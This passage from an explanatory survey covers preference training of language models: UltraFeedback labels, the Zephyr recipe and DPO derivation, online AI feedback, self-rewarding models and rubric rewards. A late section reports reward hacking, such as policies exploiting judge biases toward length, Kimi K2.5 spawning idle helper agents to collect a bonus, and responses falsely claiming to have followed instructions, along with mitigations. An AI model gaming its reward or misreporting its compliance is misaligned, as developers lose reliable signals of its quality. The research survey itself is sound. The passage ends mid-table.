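*Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how the binarised labels relate to safety. It describes rescoring 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers and counting how often each preferred the chosen response:

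| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B's separate safety score | 45.2% |

Random guessing would agree with half of the labels. The 45.2% agreement is significantly lower than that (p = 0.033), but only barely, since its margin of error is 4.4 points. The labels therefore contain little information about safety, and they slightly favour the less safe response.

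Random pairs are poorly suited to studying a conflict between helpfulness and safety, because most UltraFeedback prompts are ordinary questions with no obvious risk. For those prompts, safety scores may reflect irrelevant features of the text. The scores also come from models, so the study doesn't show which responses people would consider safer. A stronger test would have people label pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more dangerous one.

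*Helpful or Safe?* attributes the trade-off to binarisation, which reduces several values to a single verdict. That fairly describes conflicts between, say, helpfulness and truthfulness, as with responses A and B above. But Cui and colleagues had already left safety out when they chose the four qualities GPT-4 would score, so keeping all four scores would not restore it. A developer who wants a safe model needs separate safety labels, like the harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI.

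### Who may train on the data

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgements as well as responses from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard. Wang, Dong and colleagues wrote in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that several providers' terms explicitly prohibited using their models' outputs to develop competing models. They saw this as a legal risk for companies that train on datasets like UltraFeedback.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lists UltraFeedback under the MIT License, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. But that licence comes from the dataset's publishers and doesn't change any agreement a company has made with OpenAI or Google. A company that collects new labels from a commercial model is bound more directly by the provider's terms, because it has to accept them to get the labels. Those terms vary between providers and can change, so the company needs to check the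 version in force when it collects the labels.

NVIDIA avoided the problem in HelpSteer2 by using human labels. It took users' messages from ShareGPT but removed ChatGPT's replies, and had its own model write new ones where a conversation needed them. Developers can also use open-weight models both to write and to judge the responses. The licences of these models can carry restrictions too, but developers can read them before downloading, and a provider cannot cut off access halfway through the labelling.

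## Zephyr: training a small model on a stronger model's preferences

Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, in October 2023 and collected no human labels of its own to train it. Tunstall and colleagues call the approach distillation because a small student model learns from the output of stronger teachers. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the dialogues for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and GPT-4 supplied the preferences through UltraFeedback. The terms dSFT and dDPO mean ordinary SFT and DPO on data from a teacher.

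Human preferences still had an indirect influence, since OpenAI had trained both teachers with RLHF.

### The recipe

A developer could repeat the work in five steps:

1. Download Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model. Tunstall and colleagues chose it as the best of its size, about as good as a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA on many benchmarks.
2. Clean and filter UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues, down to about 200,000.
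3. Fine-tune Mistral 7B on those dialogues to get the SFT model.
4. Turn GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores into one preference pair per prompt, as described in the previous section.
5. Make two copies of the SFT model. Freeze one as a reference and train the other on the pairs with DPO.

These are the settings for the released model:

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 1 | 3 |
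| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| Learning rate schedule | 10% warm-up, then cosine decay | 10% warm-up, then linear decay |
| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | – | 0.1 |

A model trained on all 1.47 million UltraChat dialogues often got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. So the team corrected the capitalization, which was faulty in about 5% of the data, and removed dialogues with unhelpful responses of this kind.

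The learning rate for DPO is 40 times lower than for SFT. According to Lambert, after DPO came out in May 2023, developers took some months to find the suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates it needs to work well.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips of the time, or 32 to 64 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run would cost $64 to $128, far less than the roughly $17,000 estimated earlier for GPT-4's labels. The Zephyr team did not have to pay for those labels because UltraFeedback was free to download.

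### From the penalised reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the penalised reward objective of RLHF, which takes this form for a single prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error, but the best policy also has an exact formula:

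$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by the partition term $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

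Suppose only two responses are possible. The SFT model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor for B is $e^2$, or 7.39. The products are 0.9 for A and 0.739 for B, so $Z$ is 1.639, and the best policy writes B 45% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty is heavier, and the best policy writes B only 14% of the time.

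To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ drop out, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

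Tunstall and colleagues' equation for the reward omits the logarithm in front of the ratio. In the example above, B's probability rose by a factor of 4.51, whose logarithm is 1.51. The correct formula gives 0.151 + 0.049 = 0.2, which is B's reward, but omitting the logarithm would give 0.5. The omission seems to be a misprint, because the training loss in the same paper includes the logarithms.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

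$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

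This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss from the first section, but the score is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using the human-labelled Reddit summaries in some of the tests. People preferred the DPO model's summaries to a PPO model's 58% of the time.

### One update in numbers

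For each pair, training uses four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the frozen SFT model. Each is the sum of the response's token log-probabilities. The SFT model's values never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Lambert says this halves peak memory.

Before the first update, the policy and the SFT model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The formula therefore gives each response a 50% chance of being the chosen one, and the loss is 0.69.

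Now suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen response and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is

$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5$$

The probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

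The factor of 7.4 applies to the whole response, so if the response has 200 tokens, each one has become only about 1% likelier on average.

The gradient determines what the next update does with this pair. If $m$ is the margin, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this update. It was 0.5 at the start, is 0.38 now, and would be 0.62 if the policy ranked the pair wrongly by the same margin. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

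With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08. A higher $\beta$ lets the policy fit the labels while moving less from the SFT model, which is how DPO keeps the effect of the penalty without computing it.

### The results in 2023

Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr mainly on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 160 questions, half of them follow-ups, in eight areas, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and is scored by win rate.

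| Model | Size | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM | 7B | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM | 70B | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | not published | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr drew attention for how it compared with Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained on a lot of human feedback. Zephyr scored 0.48 higher on MT-Bench and 2.1 points lower on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gap is only 1.5 times its standard error, so the two models may have been equally good on that benchmark.

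Zephyr's success against the larger Llama 2 Chat doesn't show that AI labels were better than Meta's human labels. Mistral-Instruct, which started from the same pretrained model as Zephyr and had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 6.84, level with Llama 2 Chat. Much of Zephyr's success must therefore have come from Mistral 7B itself, or from how MT-Bench scores answers. Xwin-LM is a closer comparison for the training method because its developers also used a teacher's preferences, but trained with PPO instead of DPO. It started from a different pretrained model, though, so its lower scores don't show that DPO is better than PPO.

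Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. It solved 12.7% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, according to Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*. It even made a mistake in an example that the team had picked to show progress. In the example, a startup invests $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year on the same pattern, Zephyr correctly worked out that year's investment as $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

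Size also mattered for knowledge. Zephyr scored 61.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and Llama 2 Chat 69.8%.

### What each stage contributed

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to separate the effects of the two stages. The last row is the released model, which had two more epochs of DPO than the model in the row above. The figures after ± are standard errors.

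| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76% ± 1.63 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% ± 1.23 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% ± 1.44 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% ± 1.22 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% ± 1.03 |

The model failed without SFT. In the example Tunstall and colleagues give, it correctly said what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race, but then kept printing the markers that separate turns in a chat. They conclude that the model could not learn from the feedback at all, but the example suggests a narrower problem, that it had not learned when to stop. DPO is a poor way to teach this, probably because both responses in a pair follow the same chat format and the loss depends only on how they differ.

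One epoch of DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00 and the AlpacaEval score from 85.65% to 86.07%. Tunstall and colleagues describe both gains as large, but the AlpacaEval gain is only 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. Some of the MT-Bench gain could also be chance, since it has no published error estimate and rests on 160 answers per model.

The released model is better evidence for DPO. Its AlpacaEval score is 5 points above the SFT model's, about three times the standard error, and its MT-Bench score is 0.7 higher. The team chose the number of epochs using MT-Bench scores, so the MT-Bench gain is probably a little overstated.

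Further SFT on the responses that GPT-4 had ranked highest lowered both scores, although Tunstall and colleagues write that it made no impact. The 7-point drop on AlpacaEval is nearly four times its standard error. The model therefore learned something from comparing good responses with worse ones that it did not learn from copying the good ones. The result does not show whether SFT on a stronger teacher's responses would have worked as well.

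### Overfitting that did not lower the scores

Machine learning engineers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, because by then the model is memorizing its training examples. By that rule, the Zephyr team trained for far too long. Hugging Face published the full training log, and these are the figures near the end of each epoch of DPO:

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected |
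|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −5 | −20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.60 | −19 | −42 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.75 | −45 | −83 |

The training loss fell from 0.50 to 0.09 within the first 100 updates of the second epoch, when the model began to see the same pairs again, which is a sign of memorization. The held-out loss was lowest after only 400 of about 5,800 updates, at just under 0.50. By the end it had risen to 0.75, higher than the 0.69 of a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

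Yet the policy still ranked about 78% of held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy counts only which response has the higher score, while the loss also depends on the size of the margin, and the average margin had grown to 3.8. A pair ranked correctly by that margin adds 0.02 to the total loss, and a pair ranked wrongly by it adds 3.8. The policy was not wrong more often than before, but it had become far too confident when it was wrong. (The accuracies in the log are all multiples of 1/64, so each probably comes from just 64 pairs. That gives a margin of error of about ten points, too wide to detect a small decline.)

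The benchmark scores rose during these epochs, from 7.00 to 7.34 on MT-Bench and from 86.1% to 90.6% on AlpacaEval, which Tunstall and colleagues call surprising. The scores rose only when SFT had lasted a single epoch. After two or more, longer DPO training made the model worse.

Like the accuracy of reward models, the loss can mislead because it is measured on responses that other models wrote. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it nearly unrelated to the quality of the policy's own responses. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, on the human-labelled Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on pairs predicted which model wrote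 better summaries.

But the same experiments show that too much DPO can do real harm. Quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the win rates roughly followed a curve that earlier researchers had found for reward hacking in RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the peak matters more than the curve's exact shape. When $\beta$ was low, most models reached the peak within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately.

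Zephyr kept improving for three epochs, and nobody has isolated the reason. Its low learning rate and varied prompts may have helped. The choice of judge may also matter. People had labelled the summaries and GPT-4 evaluated the models, so a policy that fitted the labels too closely could score lower. GPT-4 did both for Zephyr, so a closer fit to its preferences could count as improvement. The safest practice is to save several checkpoints and have people compare their outputs, instead of relying on the loss or assuming that three epochs are right.

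Unlike the worked update, the log-ratios in the table show that Zephyr's chosen responses became much less likely, although DPO is supposed to make them more likely. An average log-ratio of −45 means that the policy's probability for a chosen response had fallen by a factor of about $10^{19}$. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, and the probabilities of the rejected responses had fallen much further. The lost probability must have gone to responses that no judge had compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and writes that its practical effect is not well understood.

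The 2024 study gives a partial defence, arguing that some decline in the probability of chosen responses is unavoidable if they resemble the SFT model's own. A policy that moves away from the SFT model tends to lower the probability of what that model used to write. In the Pythia experiments, quality improved at first while the probabilities of chosen responses fell, and worsened only later. The argument applies less directly to Zephyr, whose chosen responses came from a pool of 17 other models.

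Changing the loss can limit overfitting. The penalty in RLHF constrains the policy at every step, but nothing in the DPO loss stops the margin from growing when a pair has a single fixed label. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues with noticing, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, that a DPO policy could therefore end up giving nearly all its probability to one response. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), trains the policy toward a fixed margin. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested, the loss is $(m-1)^2$, where $m$ is the margin. At a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and training widens the margin, while at Zephyr's final margin of 3.8, the loss would be 7.8 and training would narrow it. IPO models stayed closer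 to the SFT model and declined less, and the largest hardly declined at all.

### What the team left out

Tunstall and colleagues left safety for later research. They explain that safety is harder to distil because curating suitable synthetic data from publicly available models takes extra work.

The omission was partly deliberate. According to Hugging Face, removing the alignment already built into the datasets raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text on request, which MT-Bench does not measure. When the team asked for a scam text message, both the SFT model and the DPO model wrote one asking for the victim's bank details. The DPO model added a note that the message was fake and meant for education, which a scammer could delete. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO stage would probably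 help.

The team also did not try the recipe on larger models. WizardLM and the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM still scored higher than Zephyr, and Tunstall and colleagues suggest that matching them might require a larger student model.

No human raters compared Zephyr with any other model, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred it to Llama 2 Chat, or even to its own SFT model. This is the largest gap for the purposes of this comparison. Tunstall and colleagues name their reliance on GPT-4 as the main limitation, since GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. Their results show that a small team can, in a few hours and without human labels, make a model that GPT-4 rates highly.

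### How the recipe spread

Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, credits the model with starting the wide use of DPO. Developers then used DPO or its variants to train Llama 3 Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B, so the method also worked on models far larger than Zephyr.

Later recipes still put SFT before preference training but changed the data and how much of it was used. For Tülu 3, in 2024, the Allen Institute used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, some with responses from the model in training. It then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in 2025, developers dropped the scoring step. They took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that the student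 learns from the difference in quality.

As of 2026, DPO is no longer the main tool for training the strongest models. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in most comparisons. Several leading open models also use a newer form of distillation. Developers first train specialized teachers (nine for Kimi K3), then merge their skills into one student that learns from its own responses.

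Lambert still recommends that most developers start with synthetic preference pairs and DPO, because the method is simple and performs well for the effort. He also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

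## Judging the model's own fresh responses during training

Zephyr learned only from feedback on other models' responses, which GPT-4 had scored before training began. A developer can instead have a judge assess the policy's own new responses throughout training. The feedback then applies to what the policy currently writes, but this requires much more judging and gives the policy many more chances to learn the judge's weaknesses.

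### Why fixed labels go stale

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two ways labelled responses can differ from the policy's own. If other models wrote the responses, the mismatch exists from the start. The policy also changes as it trains, so even pairs sampled from the SFT model become less like the responses it currently produces.

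DPO on a fixed dataset adjusts the probabilities of texts that the policy might never write. If the policy often makes a mistake that none of the other models made, no pair contains it, and the loss does not directly discourage it.

RLAIF avoids part of this problem because the reward model scores the policy's own responses. But the reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones in those pairs. Suppose all the summaries in the pairs were short, and the longer ones were usually better because they covered more of the post. If the policy starts writing summaries three times as long, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when the extra text is padding. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can periodically retrain it on newly labelled responses, but that is slow.

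### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues also tested a version without a reward model, called direct RLAIF. The judge reads a prompt and a single response and rates it from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). Instead of taking the most likely rating, the researchers rescale the probabilities of the ten possible ratings to add up to 1 and compute the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

They then convert this score to a reward between −1 and 1. A linear conversion would be $r = 2(s-1)/9 - 1$.

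Suppose the judge gives summary A a 20% chance of a 7, 50% of an 8 and 30% of a 9. The average is 8.1 and the reward is 0.58. Summary B has a 10% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7, 50% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, which gives an average of 7.6 and a reward of 0.47. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so using it instead of the average would give them the same reward.

A difference of 0.11 is enough to change the policy a lot, because Lee and colleagues weighted the reward by 0.95 and the penalty for moving away from the SFT model by only 0.05. With those weights, the best policy would multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{0.95 \times 0.11/0.05}$, or about 8.

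For summaries, the judge was PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy. The researchers compared direct RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same small judge labelled pairs for a reward model. Human raters gave these results:

| Comparison | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size judge with a reward model preferred to SFT | 68% | 59% |
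| Direct RLAIF preferred to same-size judge with a reward model | 60% | 56% |

Direct RLAIF also beat the SFT model 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. In that experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the policy improved using feedback from its own initial version.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the live judge had an advantage on summaries because it doesn't go stale and because no information is lost in training a reward model to copy it. The rating format may also have helped, because PaLM 2 XS had a strong position bias when comparing pairs, and a judge that reads one response at a time can't have that bias. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI scores agreed with people more than AI choices between two responses did. Lee and colleagues' experiment changed all of these things at once, so it doesn't show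 how much staleness mattered.

### Online feedback for DPO

Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO. At each training step, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and DPO updates the policy on the resulting pairs. The updated policy writes the next responses. The researchers call this online training, as opposed to offline training on a fixed dataset.

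The policy was again PaLM 2 XS, with PaLM 2 L as the judge. For comparison, they trained offline DPO models on the existing human-labelled pairs. Human raters compared the two:

| Task | Online DPO won | Tie | Offline DPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Raters comparing summaries from four policies preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%; the rest were ties. The online DPO policy wrote much longer summaries, which raters tend to like, but its summaries also scored higher than others of similar length.

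AI labels on fresh responses beat human labels on old responses from other models by a wide margin. This doesn't show that the AI labels themselves were better, because the two sets of labels were for different responses. Having people label the online policy's responses would have tested that, but it would have been very expensive.

The judge's quality still mattered a lot. Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges and had another model, Gemini Pro, compare the results:

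| Judge | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With the smallest judge, online DPO did worse than offline DPO trained on human labels, so fresh responses did not make up for the weak judge. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving the two methods average quality scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5, respectively.

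The researchers also tested staleness more directly by training an online DPO policy with RLAIF's fixed reward model in place of the live judge. Both versions learned from their own fresh responses, but the reward-model version won less than 30% of comparisons. Some of that gap may be due to size, since the reward model was probably much smaller than PaLM 2 L.

### Models that judge themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and judge. They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response. A language model had written those evaluations, but the researchers kept only the ones whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as humans had.

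The fine-tuned model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied. After training on 3,964 such pairs with DPO, the improved model wrote and scored new responses, which gave 6,942 pairs for a second round. This process refreshed the labels once per round rather than at every training step.

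| | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Response length, relative to the SFT model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

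The model's judging improved along with its writing, but most of that skill came from people. An SFT model trained without the 1,630 evaluation examples agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3.

Self-judging did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think their method mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. A model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to tell which of its four answers is right. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of self-judging methods.

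Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives one reason. As the policy improves, its best and worst responses to a prompt become more alike. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so it shrinks towards zero. The paper addresses this partly by taking rejected responses from the original model when those score lower, which keeps the chosen and rejected responses different.

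*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) aims to improve the model's judging. The model also evaluates its own judgments, and training on those evaluations brought its choices closer to GPT-4's. This may or may not mean that it agrees more with people.

### What developers have done since

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, adopted part of this approach. It extended the UltraFeedback pipeline with 19,444 pairs in which one response came from its own SFT model, alongside 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models. GPT-4o scored the responses on UltraFeedback's four aspects. Including the SFT model's responses improved average benchmark results.

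These pairs reduce the mismatch at the start of training, but the developers did not refresh them as the policy changed. The choice among strong judges made little difference. In a test on 10,000 prompts, models averaged 57.3 across the benchmarks when trained on labels from GPT-4o, 57.2 with labels from Llama 3.1 405B, and 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B.

People wrote many of the prompts for Tülu 3, including real users' requests from the WildChat collection, but they supplied none of the preference labels. Adding new prompts helped more than adding response pairs for the same prompts. With the same set of UltraFeedback prompts, training on 383,000 pairs did about as well as training on 64,000.

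Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, moved to live self-judging with Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a version of the same model acts as critic and ranks them by pairwise comparison. The critic follows three kinds of written criteria:

- core rubrics for the assistant's basic values
- prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking
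- rubrics that Moonshot's data team writes for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training. It takes K2's responses to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, and trains the critic on which ones were correct. Moonshot hopes that learning to recognise correct work will also make the critic better at judging essays and answers to open questions. It reports improvements in areas such as creative writing and complex reasoning, but doesn't report a comparison with a fixed critic, so it is unclear how well this skill transfers.

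For K2, people still wrote the rubrics, complex prompts for instruction-following, and the initial harmful prompts for safety training. The critic's training also started with a mixture of public and in-house preference data. Moonshot kept this kind of judge for its next model, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using it for responses to images as well as text.

Rubric rewards take the same approach to tasks without a checkable answer, such as medical advice or a research report. The methods differ mainly in who writes the criteria.

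Experts curated the rubrics in the small trial described in *Autorubric*. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. A response that fails an essential criterion is invalid. This saves developers from writing a rubric for every prompt, but they need a good reference answer first.

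The policy being trained can also judge its own responses. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that a policy improved on hard tasks by grading itself against rubrics, with fewer training resources than a separate reward model requires. The experiments covered only HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods rely on an existing rubric. In its method, the policy also researches and writes the criteria.

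In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric before answering and earns reward for meeting it, so it could score well by listing a few trivial requirements. The training therefore also rewards answers for meeting a trusted rubric that the model didn't write.

### How a policy learns to exploit its judge

A small bias in a judge can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.3 points to responses that end with an offer of further help, while differences in quality typically shift the score by more than a point. In a single comparison, the response with the offer wins only about 58% of the time, which nobody would notice. Over 10,000 comparisons, the differences in quality mostly cancel out, but the 0.3-point bias remains. Training then makes the offer more common without making responses more useful.

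Labels collected once can contain the same bias as a live judge, but DPO on fixed pairs can reward only the habits that appear in those pairs. With a live judge, the policy keeps generating new wordings, and training reinforces whichever ones score well.

Guo and colleagues measured how closely a policy follows its judge. When they prompted the judge to favour responses that were "helpful and very short" instead of just helpful, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. The researchers had asked for shorter responses, but an unintended preference in the judge would affect the policy in the same way.

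The self-rewarding model may be an example of that. Over two rounds, its win rate doubled and its responses became 2.3 times as long, while its scores on mathematics and science questions fell. Yuan and colleagues say that the extra length may have contributed to the higher win rate, and that they did not study whether reward hacking occurred. In their own blind comparison of 50 responses from each round with the SFT model's, they preferred the later models, so the improvement was probably not all due to length.

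Kimi K2.5 is a clearer case, although the policy exploited a simple formula instead of a judge. Moonshot wanted the model to divide large tasks among helper agents working in parallel, so it added a reward for creating them. The model learned to create many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot then added a reward for completed subtasks, and gradually reduced both bonuses to zero so that only the final result counted.

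Besides penalising the model for moving away from the SFT model, developers limit exploitation in other ways. For Kimi K2, Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised responses that went over it. It also ran code to check requirements such as length, and separately checked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes taking length into account when choosing pairs. Simply removing very long responses lowered win rates.

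Training systems can also change the criteria during training. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model checks the policy's responses for signs of exploitation, such as stuffing in keywords from the rubric, flattery or needless length. It then either patches the rubric to close the loophole or raises the standard. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a system for AI agents looks for criteria that no longer help separate good work from bad because nearly every attempt gets the same verdict, and replaces them with sharper ones.

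A developer can't tell from a judge's rising scores whether the policy has improved, because a policy that exploits the judge also scores higher. Guo and colleagues tracked progress with Gemini Pro because it had not supplied the training labels, then confirmed the main results with human raters. The human check matters most because different AI judges can share a weakness.

### What live judging costs

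The cost depends on how many responses the judge has to read. Guo and colleagues found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, which required about 256,000 pairs, and they trained for up to about 12,000 steps. The table below applies the earlier cost estimates per label to those numbers:

| Labelling | Pairs | Human, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
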